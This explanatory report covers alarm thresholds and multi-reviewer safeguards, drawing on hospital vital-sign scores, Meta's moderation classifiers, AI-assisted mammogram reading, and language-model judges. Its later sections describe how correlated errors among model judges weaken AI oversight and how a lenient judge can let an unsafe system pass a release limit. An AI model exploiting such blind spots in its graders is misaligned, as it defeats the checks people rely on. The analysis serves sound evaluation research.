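*Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* (van Rossum, Bekhuis and colleagues, 2023) shows the effect of checking more often more clearly. The researchers recorded vital signs every minute in patients at a Dutch hospital after surgery on the gullet or stomach, or for a broken hip. The analysis covered 46 patients, 14 of whom had a total of 15 complications. The hospital used a score similar to NEWS, with a physician called at 3 and a rapid response team at 5. The researchers applied different alarm rules to the recordings afterwards, so no alarms sounded on the ward.

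With a limit of 5 and a new score every minute, the sensors would have raised 31 alarms per patient per day, compared with 0.1 when nurses took observations about three times a day. In a 30-patient ward, that is 930 alarms a day instead of three. The researchers counted a new alarm whenever the score rose to a higher level at or above the limit, so a patient whose score wavered between 4 and 5 could trigger many alarms.

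Averaging the readings over each hour reduced the number to 1.2. The table compares several rules. Its last column gives the calculated share of 24-hour periods that would contain at least one alarm if alarms came at random at the same average rate.

| Rule | Alarms per patient per day | False alarms | Complications preceded by an alarm within 24 hours | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
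| Nurses, limit of 5 | 0.1 | 54% | 27% | 10% |
| Sensors, hourly, limit of 5 | 1.2 | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| Sensors, hourly, limit of 3 | 2.0 | 85% | 80% | 86% |
| Sensors, hourly, any one vital sign far from normal | 2.0 | 84% | 87% | 86% |

Random alarms at the same rate would have done about as well as the sensors, even though the sensors seem to give earlier warning of many more complications than the nurses' scores. The nurses' scores beat chance by more. This comparison is rough because there were only 15 complications and because real alarms come in clusters, which would lower the chance figures. The sensor scores did carry some information, since they were at 5 or more in a median of 25 per cent of hours for patients with complications and 8 per cent for the others. Van Rossum and colleagues also suspected that some early alarms reflected normal variation or recovery from surgery rather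 than the coming complication.

In an Israeli study, *Assessing the Usability of a Novel Wearable Remote Patient Monitoring Device*, Itelman, Shlomai and colleagues (2022) calculated the NEWS early-warning score every five minutes for 217 patients whom doctors considered likely to deteriorate. They counted patients rather than alarms. The score rose above 5 at least once in 16 of the 24 patients who deteriorated, on average 29 hours before staff noticed, but also in 150 of the 193 who did not. Patients with an alert were, if anything, slightly less likely to deteriorate than the average patient in the study (9.6 against 11.1 per cent).

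The individual readings could still have been accurate. The average patient wore the monitor for 48 hours, or 576 readings. If the readings were independent, a specificity of 99.74 per cent per reading (a false alarm rate of 0.26 per cent) would be enough to produce at least one false alarm in 78 per cent of patients, which is a specificity of 22 per cent per patient.

Some of the 150 alerts may also have been right. Doctors could not see the wearable data, but they had ordinary monitors and may have treated the same problem before it became serious. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts*, a study of drivers, points out that an earlier alert gives the danger more time to go away, which makes the alert look false. An alert 29 hours ahead leaves plenty of time for a patient's problem to go away.

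### Attempts to reduce the alarms

Averaging over a longer period removes brief errors. In the Dutch recordings, two-hour averages cut the alarms to 0.8 per patient per day. In *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, which used data from patients monitored at home, lengthening the averages from five minutes to four hours cut the number of periods with a low-oxygen alarm by 71 per cent. But averaging delays the alarm and can hide a short, real deterioration. It also doesn't correct for a sensor that always reads too low. Wilson and colleagues had already taken the median of five minutes of readings, and 86 per cent of their alerts at 5 were still false.

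A persistence rule delays the alarm until a bad reading has lasted for some time. If readings are independent and 1 per cent are false, two false readings in a row occur only once in 10,000 pairs. But if a false reading lasts for four checks on average, requiring two in a row removes only a quarter of the false episodes. The rule is therefore good at preventing false alarms when a patient briefly moves a finger, but not when a misplaced sensor keeps giving false readings.

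*Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* tested alarm rules ranging from an oxygen level below 90 per cent for 15 seconds to one below 84 per cent for 45 seconds. Lower limits and longer delays reduced the alarms for a patient with frequent short dips. A patient whose average level was close to the limit still set off many alarms at every limit tested.

Hospitals can also choose a new limit. In the home-monitoring data, lowering the oxygen limit from 92 to 91 per cent cut the periods with an alarm by a third, and a set of rules that mostly required several abnormal signs at once reduced them by 70 to 91 per cent. Small changes do not always help. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found no significant difference in heart-rate alarms after staff adjusted the limits. For one patient, staff lowered the limit from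 50 to 48 beats a minute, and 41 more alarms followed in 2.6 hours because the patient's pulse kept dropping just below 48.

Fewer alarms can also mean more missed deteriorations, and the right balance depends on how soon the next check will come. *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization* warns that limits and delays chosen for continual monitoring may not suit occasional checks, which may need higher sensitivity. A monitor can delay its alarm for ten minutes in case a bad reading does not persist, but a nurse who will not be back for six hours should act on that reading.

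### How many alarms can a person answer?

In oil refineries and chemical plants, engineers set limits for individual alarms and for the number of alarms an operator should receive. The main guides are EEMUA 191, from an association of industrial equipment users (*Alarm Systems*, fourth edition, 2024), and ISA-18.2, an American standard. An earlier edition of EEMUA 191 recommended an average of less than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, the guides give 12 alarms an hour as the most an operator can manage over the long term, a figure based largely on companies' practical experience. Drawing on both guides, the Institution of Chemical Engineers defines an alarm flood as a rate too high to manage, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes.

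The 930 alarms a day on the imagined 30-patient ward come to 39 an hour, more than three times this standard's maximum of 12 for one operator. Hourly averaging reduces them to 36 a day, or 1.5 an hour, which is well below the maximum. But that maximum can't simply be applied to a ward, because a plant operator can often respond from a control panel, while a score of 5 requires a clinician to go and assess the patient. If each assessment took 20 minutes, 36 of them would occupy one clinician for 12 hours a day.

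A manageable alarm rate doesn't guarantee a response either. In 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people. HPOG, which publishes guidance on human performance in the oil and gas industry, reports that operators there routinely ignored alarms, which ordinarily numbered 300 to 400 a day and reached 8,500 during one incident. The ordinary rate was 13 to 17 an hour, only slightly above the maximum in the guides. Operators may have ignored the alarms because so few required action. Under IChemE's definition, an alarm must require operator action, so an alarm about a patient whom doctors are already treating doesn't qualify, even if the score is accurate.

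Psychologists call it the cry-wolf effect when people respond less to alarms after many false ones. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes earlier research in which people who had experienced frequent false alarms trusted the system less and responded more slowly and less often. It attributes the problem to designers who set alarm limits very low to miss as few dangers as possible.

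Results from experiments with drivers are less consistent. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with warning systems that gave more false alarms, and others in which compliance stayed about the same. In its own second experiment, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. One earlier study found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard. The evidence supports a limit on false alarms but does not give a single rate at which people stop responding.

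### When a classifier sorts the alarms

A classifier can screen the monitors' alarms before they reach the nurse and silence those it classifies as false. The limit on how many alarms the monitors produce then loses its purpose, because a program can process 8,500 alarms without getting tired. The definition of an alarm flood also loses its purpose when it refers to alarms that no person sees. A hospital that had raised the monitors' cut-off only to spare the nurses could lower it again and let the classifier filter the extra alarms.

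The limits on what reaches the nurse still apply, as do the response deadlines and the NEWS2 rules about who should come. Sorting alarms with a classifier first can make those limits easier to meet. Suppose 17 of every 100 alarms are real, as with the hourly sensor scores at a limit of 5, and the classifier passes on 90 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. The nurse then receives about 24 alarms instead of 100, and nearly two-thirds of them are real, which should also reduce the cry-wolf effect.

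Letting a classifier silence alarms adds another chance to miss something, as does having people reinspect the vials that a machine has rejected. Silencing an alarm is an acceptance decision that no person checks, so the hospital needs a limit on how many real alarms the classifier may silence. Such sorting could handle most alerts. *Alert Reduction and Telemonitoring Process Optimization for Improving Efficiency* estimates that automated steps could process about 86 per cent of the alerts in one remote-monitoring programme.

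### Meta asks its classifiers to be more certain

Meta, which uses very broad automated checking on Facebook and Instagram, raised its cut-offs. It had announced in January 2025 that it would try to make fewer mistakes in removing content. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), it was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and one or two in every ten of those removals may have been wrong.

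Meta switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes and raised the confidence level that others needed to reach before removing anything. In some cases it added several layers of review. For less serious violations, it relied more on users to report a problem first, which restored some of the human filtering that is lost when every item is checked automatically. It continued to search actively for illegal and highly harmful material.

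Meta reported that mistakes in the United States had halved by the end of March 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent on a weekly basis. Mistakes can fall because a company removes less, and Meta reported acting on less content in a range of policy areas. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure of the classifiers. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives worldwide precision of about 91 per cent for Facebook and 92 per cent for Instagram at the end of June 2026. If the estimate for December 2024 is comparable, precision was then 80 to 90 per cent, so it has improved less than the fall in mistakes in the United States suggests.

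Missed violations show up in what Meta calls prevalence, the estimated share of content views that go to material which breaks its rules. This measures what remains after the classifiers and reviewers have acted, unlike prevalence in a review queue. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07 per cent at the end of 2024 to about 0.09 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise partly to people sharing more of this content and partly to its effort to reduce enforcement mistakes. After a further rise in the second quarter, it directly blamed the changes made to reduce those mistakes and said it had taken steps to limit the effect. Bullying and harassment rose by about 0.01 percentage points in the first quarter, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing in March. It reported little change for most other kinds of content.

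The later figures are harder to interpret, and all of them come from Meta itself. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) credits adjustments to automatic detection with reducing the prevalence of violent content on Facebook from 0.19–0.20 to 0.15–0.16 per cent in late 2025. By the second quarter of 2026 prevalence was back at 0.20–0.21 per cent, which Meta attributed to world events. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, objects that Meta now measures prevalence under the looser content rules it adopted in January 2025, so material that used to count as a violation may no longer appear in the figures.

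Still, Meta's own account of early 2025 fits the expected trade-off between misses and false alarms. Higher cut-offs brought fewer wrongful removals and, at least for violent content, more misses. Meta has also used language models to take posts out of reviewers' queues when the models are highly confident that the posts are harmless. This gives reviewers more time for likely violations, but they can't catch the models' mistakes on posts they no longer see.

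## Do rules that need several reviewers to agree still protect?

Meta's extra layers of review are one form of an old safeguard, asking more than one reviewer. A second reviewer can catch what the first missed, but adds little if both tend to miss the same items. Replacing one reviewer with a classifier can therefore weaken or strengthen an agreement rule, even if the classifier is just as accurate as the person.

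### Either reader, both readers, or an arbiter

Suppose two readers each miss 10 per cent of hazardous items and wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. Under the rule "flag if either flags", a hazard gets through only when both readers miss it, which happens for 1 per cent of hazards. But the pair flags 9.75 per cent of harmless items, nearly twice as many as one reader would. Under "flag only if both flag", false alarms fall to 0.25 per cent and misses rise to 19 per cent, because a hazard now gets through if either reader misses it.

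With a third reader, an organisation can follow the majority. The majority decision of three independent readers like these would miss 2.8 per cent of hazards and flag 0.7 per cent of harmless items. Both rates are lower than a single reader's, but all three readers have to read every item.

Screening programmes save time by sending an arbiter only some cases, such as those on which two readers disagree. If the arbiter recalled every disputed case, the rule would become "flag if either reader flags", and if the arbiter dismissed them all, it would become "flag only if both readers flag". Real arbiters recall some disputed cases and dismiss others, so a service's results depend on how readily its arbiters recall women.

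European guidelines recommend double reading to keep sensitivity high, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. Arbitration then limits false alarms. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study, led by Nuala Healy of Cambridge University Hospitals, in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection. Kerschke, Weigel and colleagues (2021) report in *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process* that up to a quarter of examinations in Germany go to a discussion between the two readers and a third. The three readers dismiss most of these examinations and recall 41 women in every 1,000 screened. Six of those recalled have cancer.

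### When two readers miss the same hazards

If two readers each miss a share p of hazards, and the correlation between their misses is ρ (the Greek letter rho), the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p(1 − p).

The first term is the share of cases that two independent readers would both miss. The second is the extra share they both miss because their errors are correlated. With a miss rate of 10 per cent and a correlation of 0.6, the terms are 1 and 5.4 per cent, so both readers miss 6.4 per cent of cases. If the second reader is a copy of the first, the correlation is 1 and both miss the same 10 per cent, so the second reading catches nothing the first missed.

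The table applies the same correlation to the false alarms.

| Two readers | Either flags: misses | Either flags: false alarms | Both flag: misses | Both flag: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.0% | 9.75% | 19.0% | 0.25% |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 6.4% | 6.9% | 13.6% | 3.1% |
| Copies | 10.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |

A correlation of 0.6 has the same effect as a second reader who copies the first reader's answer on 60 per cent of items and judges the rest independently. If three readers shared one answer on 60 per cent of items, their majority would miss 7.1 per cent of hazards instead of 2.8 per cent.

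Readers' misses can be just as correlated when they never see each other's answers, because some hazards are harder to see than others. Suppose that about 84 per cent of hazards are so obvious that nobody misses them, and each reader independently misses 64 per cent of the rest. Each reader then misses 10 per cent of all hazards, and 6.4 per cent are missed by both.

### A program in the first reader's place

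In a study published in 2023, researchers in Southern Denmark tested what would happen if a program replaced the first of two mammogram readers. They used 257,671 mammograms taken between 2014 and 2018, and records of which women had cancer diagnosed at screening or in the following two years. The program was Transpara 1.7.0, which is closely related to the version in the Los Angeles comparison. They combined its results with the second reader's original decisions and, where the case had gone to arbitration, the arbiter's. Where the program created a new disagreement, they simulated an arbiter as accurate as the real ones.

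They tried two cut-offs. The lower one gave the program the same sensitivity as the first readers, 63.7 per cent, and the higher one gave it the same specificity, 97.8 per cent. The program did worse than the first readers at both cut-offs when it worked alone, but it did better as one of two readers. Alone, it recalled 48 per cent more women at the lower cut-off, and its sensitivity was 5.1 percentage points lower at the higher one.

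| Change from two human readers with arbitration | Lower cut-off | Higher cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screening | 54 fewer | 66 fewer |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 100 more | 79 more |
| All cancers flagged (of 2,014) | 46 more | 13 more (not significant) |
| Women recalled | 1,708 more (25%) | no significant change |
| Cases sent to arbitration | 5,831 more (78%) | 2,841 more (38%) |

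The arbitration rate rose from about 2.9 per cent of examinations to 5.1 per cent at the lower cut-off and 4.0 per cent at the higher one. At the lower cut-off, the service would have recalled about 37 more women for each additional cancer detected. At the higher cut-off, a parity test on total cancers and recalls would have shown no significant difference, even though the pair missed 66 cancers that had been detected before and detected 79 others.

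The gains are less certain than the losses. The researchers counted a cancer as found if the program flagged the woman's examination, without checking whether it had marked the right place. In an earlier study of an older version, only 58 per cent of the between-screening cancers that the program flagged were both marked in the right place and potentially detectable at the time. If that share applied here, the lower cut-off would gain about as many cancers as it lost, and the higher one would have a net loss of about 20.

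The Danish results also show that human readers' misses were never independent. First readers missed 36.3 per cent of cancers. If equally good second readers had missed cancers independently, both would have missed about 13 per cent, but the whole process missed 26.1 per cent. If both readers had missed all of those cancers, the correlation between their misses would be 0.56. The true correlation is lower, because arbiters dismissed some cancers that one reader had flagged. Much of the overlap probably comes from cancers that were invisible or absent at screening, which no second reader could have caught.

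An organisation considering replacing a reader with a program should therefore check whether the program and the remaining reader would miss the same cases more or less often than the two readers did. In Southern Denmark, this seems to have happened less often. At the lower cut-off, the program missed as many cancers as the first readers, but the program and the second reader together missed fewer than the first and second readers together.

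### Flags that only the software raised

The Danish simulation assumed that arbiters would be as accurate with a program's flags as with a colleague's. A trial at a Stockholm hospital, ScreenTrustCAD, recorded what arbiters do. Two radiologists and a program from the company Lunit read mammograms from 54,991 women, and any flag sent the case to a discussion between two radiologists. The table combines figures from Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer* and AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?*

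| Who flagged the case | Cases discussed | Recalled | Recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| Software only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| Two radiologists, not the software | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the software | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 25% |
| All three | not given | 82.6% | 34.2% |

When only the software had flagged a woman, the arbiters recalled her about a third as often as when only one radiologist had, yet they found twice as many cancers among these women. Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, who led the analysis, suggested that the arbiters relied more on a colleague's opinion than on the software's flags, which could hide part of the software's benefit.

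But a high cancer rate among the women the arbiters recalled does not show that they dismissed too many others. The software may have raised a few very good flags and many poor ones, in which case the arbiters were right to be selective. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a British study known as GEMINI, found a similar pattern. A program flagged 1,345 cases for additional human review, and the reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. They dismissed more than half of the flags after looking at earlier mammograms, which the program could not use.

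Settling the question requires following the women whom the arbiters decided not to recall. The Stockholm team planned to do this, and AIMS, a study by Google and several NHS organisations, has done it with older cases. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), 22 readers arbitrated 8,732 cases under their own services' rules, with a program replacing the second reader. Sensitivity and specificity after arbitration were no worse than with two human readers, within a margin that France's Institut national du cancer gives as 5 per cent. However, Xi and Golden report in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (2026) that arbiters overruled the program on 93 women who did have cancer. Most of these cancers were found between screenings or at the next one, so the signs were hard to see.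 Xi and Golden work for Google, which developed the program and has an interest in blaming the arbiters, but 39 months of follow-up support the count.

The Stockholm table also shows that two people can raise the same false alarm. When two radiologists flagged a case and the software did not, the arbiters recalled most of the women and only 2.5 per cent had cancer. A rule that treats agreement between reviewers as strong evidence can therefore lead to recalls of women who don't have cancer.

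Replacing a reader with a program also gives the arbiters more work. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the companion paper from AIMS, this replacement cut human readings before arbitration by 46.4 per cent but increased arbitration readings by 60.3 per cent. Total reading time still fell by about a third. These figures come from a simulation on past cases, and such simulations may underestimate the arbitration load, according to *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*. A service whose arbiters are already overstretched could save radiologists' time overall and still have a backlog. If the arbiters responded by dismissing cases more readily, the rule would become closer to "flag only if both flag".

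Kerschke and colleagues tested a program at the arbitration stage, using 2,257 examinations of women whom human readers had recalled. If the program had been able to veto recalls, it would have spared about 600 women a false alarm but missed 17 of the 295 malignant lesions that the arbiters had sent for further tests.

### A replacement in routine use

BreastScreen NSW, the public screening programme in New South Wales, Australia, used two radiologists and an arbiter until 29 November 2024. It then began using software in place of a human reader in routine screening, starting with selected images from women aged 50 to 59. Rough (2026), in *Mammogram-reading software to fill holes left by looming radiologist shortage*, reports that software will replace one of the two radiologists for all women at their first screen, after a staged introduction showed 20 per cent fewer recalls.

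The programme's own announcement, NSW Government's *BreastScreen NSW expands machine reading to all women*, gives that figure only as a prediction that about 500 fewer women, or 20 per cent, would return for further tests by the end of 2025. It reports that the software read more than 19,000 images and detected more than 130 cancers, but doesn't give a comparison group or the number of cancers that surfaced later.

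A fall of that size is plausible. Imperial College London's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists* reports 39.3 per cent fewer recalls at first screens in AIMS, along with more cancers found, though AIMS used different software. But fewer recalls could also mean that arbiters are dismissing the software's flags as readily as those in Stockholm did. The number of cancers diagnosed between screenings will help show whether the missing recalls were unnecessary.

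### Software that decides how many people read

In Sweden's MASAI trial, the software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, but radiologists decided whether to recall a woman. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the software's score and its marks on the image. Most women therefore had their examination read by one radiologist instead of two.

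*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading, then counted interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one.

| | Software-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
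| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and describes this as "fewer missed cancer cases". The difference could easily be due to chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer interval cancers to 18 per cent more, just inside the trial's limit of 20 per cent more. The trial does show that radiologists can read 44 per cent less without a large rise in interval cancers.

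The gain in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it comes mainly from extra cancers found at screening. The published rates imply about 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may still help, and Lund University describes them as mostly small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. Some might never have caused harm, but two years of follow-up is too short to show how many.

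MASAI therefore can't show that software can safely replace one of two voters. It tested a single radiologist with software support for most women, and two for the women most likely to have cancer. The risk in this design is that a cancer with a low score gets only one reader. In Norwegian data, the software version used in MASAI scored 87.1 per cent of the cancers found by screening at 10, but only 45 per cent of interval cancers. The single reader is the only safeguard for the rest, and seeing a low score might make that reader less suspicious.

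### Panels of language models

AI developers often use one language model to judge another's answers because human judges are slow and expensive. Some use a panel of models, hoping the others will outvote a judge that makes a mistake. Researchers have measured how much the judges' mistakes overlap.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine model judges on about 1,000 items with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their average vote is about as reliable as that of

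n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent judges. For the nine, this comes to 2.18. More judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ, or about 2.6 here.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. On those 51 items, "flag if either flags", a majority vote and a rule requiring unanimity would all give the same wrong answer.

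*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less overlap among ten judges, but their unanimous vote still provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent judges. Choosing judges from different model families, or varying their instructions or training runs, did not remove the shared errors.

Earlier research suggests that the problem may grow as models improve. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. (This 60 per cent is not the ρ of 0.6 in the earlier formula. It measures which wrong answer the models chose, whereas ρ measures how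 often they are wrong together.)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models with a different measure, and warned that it could undermine panels of models. They also showed why raw agreement between judges is a poor check. Two independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time agree on 82 per cent of yes-or-no questions by chance. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, they agree on 93 per cent. The second judge then adds much less, even though the higher agreement may look reassuring.

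Both 2025 papers used multiple-choice questions, and neither tested the newest models, so their figures may not apply to safety judgements. People share errors too, as the Danish readers did, but Kim and colleagues cite research on creative tasks in which language models' responses resembled each other much more than people's did. This is some reason to expect two models to be less independent than two people.

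### Choosing a second reviewer who errs differently

A person and a classifier may share fewer mistakes than two people or two models do. In Stockholm, the software flagged 19 women with cancer whom neither radiologist had flagged. People also find cancers that software misses. In AIMS, two human readers found 40 cancers that a person and the program together missed, and the researchers considered 35 of them high-risk. But the mistakes of people and software are far from independent. Sarah Verboom of Radboud University Medical Center says in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* that radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the software was uncertain about.

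A second reviewer's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well a pair protects. Suppose two people each miss 10 per cent of hazards, the correlation between their misses is 0.4, and the rule is "flag if either flags". The pair then misses only the hazards that both people miss, which are 4.6 per cent of the total. The table shows what happens when one of three classifiers replaces one of the people.

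| Classifier's own misses | Correlation with the remaining person | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 2.8% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| 8% | 0.7 | 6.5% |

The pair would miss fewer hazards than before with the classifier that misses 15 per cent, and more with the one that misses 8 per cent, yet only the second classifier would meet the parity criterion.

A rule that only requires two reviewers does not distinguish between these cases, and somebody could satisfy it by running one model twice. To apply it to a classifier, an organisation needs to give both reviewers the same known hazards, keep each from seeing the other's answers, and count the hazards that both miss. The test has to be large. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that no more than 1 per cent of hazards get past both reviewers would take 299 hazards with no joint misses, according to the formula for weld inspectors.

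## Can a safety limit based on human ratings be used with a language model as the grader?

Developers use language-model judges to count unsafe answers across a whole test as well as to rate single answers. Suppose an organisation will release a system only if people rate no more than 2 per cent of its answers to a set of test questions as unsafe. Human rating is slow, so the organisation has a language model do it instead and keeps the limit at 2 per cent. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, report that a reviewer typically got through 10 to 15 customer-service conversations in a six-hour day. The judge's errors now affect the total, and when unsafe answers are rare, most of the answers it counts as unsafe can be safe ones that it misjudged.

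### The measured rate

Let r be the true unsafe rate, which for now means the share of answers that people would rate unsafe. The judge flags most of the unsafe answers and, by mistake, some of the safe ones, so

measured rate = r × sensitivity + (1 − r) × (1 − specificity).

*SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides real figures. The paper presents a way to make models that answer spoken questions refuse harmful requests more reliably. To count harmful answers, the team used as a judge a small language model that other researchers had trained for that purpose. People then labelled 500 answers without seeing the judge's labels.

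| | Judge: safe | Judge: unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 | 314 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 | 186 |

The judge's sensitivity is 98.4 per cent (183/186) and its specificity is 86.3 per cent (271/314). In all 43 false alarms, the model refused the request and then added something harmless, such as an explanation of why the request was dangerous, and the judge flagged the response because of its topic.

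If a judge with these error rates grades 1,000 answers from a system whose true unsafe rate is 1 per cent, it flags nearly all of the 10 unsafe answers and about 136 of the 990 safe ones. The measured rate is 14.5 per cent, so the system fails a 2 per cent limit that it would have met with human raters. Even a system that never gave an unsafe answer would have a measured rate of 13.7 per cent.

A lenient judge causes the opposite problem. The table compares the SARSteer judge with a hypothetical one that catches half of unsafe answers and wrongly flags 0.3 per cent of safe ones.

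| True unsafe rate | Measured by the SARSteer judge | Measured by the lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 14.5% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 15.4% | 1.3% |
| 3% | 16.2% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 17.9% | 2.8% |

Suppose the limit is 2 per cent. A system with a true unsafe rate of 3 per cent exceeds it, but passes because the lenient judge's estimate is only 1.8 per cent. With this judge, systems with true unsafe rates of up to about 3.4 per cent would pass.

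Lin and colleagues argue that, because almost all of their judge's errors are on the side of caution, their published rates are upper bounds and their defence works at least as well as it appears to. This argument is reasonable for comparing two versions of a system. If the judge's error rates are the same for both versions, a true fall of 10 points shows up as 8.5. The argument doesn't help with a fixed limit, because an unsafe rate of at most 14.5 per cent could still be above or below a 2 per cent limit.

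### Why agreement is a poor guide

Developers often validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people. At a true unsafe rate of 3 per cent, the SARSteer judge would agree with people on 87 per cent of answers and the lenient judge on 98 per cent. An organisation that chose the judge with the higher agreement would pick the lenient one, even though it passes a system that should fail.

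In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers and criticised this practice for making no allowance for chance.

Cohen's kappa allows for chance. It divides the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The SARSteer judge has a kappa of 0.81, which researchers usually consider strong, but people rated 37 per cent of the answers in the sample used to calculate it unsafe. If the judge kept the same sensitivity and specificity on a system with an unsafe rate of 1 per cent, its kappa would be 0.11. A kappa from a sample with many unsafe answers is therefore a poor guide to how the judge will perform on a system that is nearly ready for release. Sensitivity and specificity are more useful to report, because anyone can put them into the formula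 with the unsafe rate they expect.

### Undoing the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, the formula can run backwards. Grouping the terms that contain r gives

measured rate = (1 − specificity) + r × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Subtracting the false alarm rate and dividing by the bracket gives

r = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the SARSteer judge, a measured rate of 14.5 per cent becomes (0.145 − 0.137) / 0.847, or about 1 per cent. The correction works only if sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1, meaning the judge does better than chance.

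Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for epidemiologists estimating how common a disease was from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval. The paper also shows that the same judge can overestimate or underestimate a rate, depending on its true value. The SARSteer judge overestimates any unsafe rate below about 89 per cent, while the lenient judge overestimates only rates below 0.6 per cent.

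Lee and colleagues tested the correction on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They had people's votes for every pair, hid most of them, and used a language model to estimate how often each of six models won. The corrected intervals contained the win rate from people's votes 95 to 99 per cent of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. That may be narrow enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to check a limit of 2 per cent.

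An organisation can convert the limit instead of the measured rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) puts the human limit into the first formula in place of r. For the SARSteer judge, a human limit of 2 per cent becomes a judge limit of 15.4 per cent. The paper then lowers the converted limit by a safety margin, because nobody knows the judge's error rates exactly. With the margin, a system that breaches the human limit has no more than a chosen chance of passing, such as 5 per cent.

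### The false alarm rate has to be known very precisely

The SARSteer judge's false alarm rate comes from 314 safe answers, of which it wrongly flagged 43. A different 314 might by chance have produced 35 or 50 false alarms. That difference would change the corrected rate a lot when unsafe answers are rare, because nearly all the judge's flags are then false alarms.

If the judge grades an unlimited number of answers, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately the square root of

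[(1 − r)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / safe answers checked + r² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / unsafe answers checked] / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)².

When r is 1 per cent, the second term is negligible because r is squared. The first term gives a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a 95 per cent interval would run from zero to about 5.5 per cent. That is too wide to tell whether the system met a limit of 2 per cent. Having the judge grade more answers would not help. People would have to check about 26,000 safe answers to reduce the standard error to a quarter of a percentage point.

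Feng and colleagues' margin leads to the same problem. With 10,000 judged answers and a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a system, the margin lowers the converted limit from 15.4 to 12.2 per cent. A flawless system would be expected to score 13.7 per cent, so it would fail. For it to have an even chance of passing, the human limit would have to be at least about 3.7 per cent. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method with a limit of 25 per cent, where a margin of this size matters much less.

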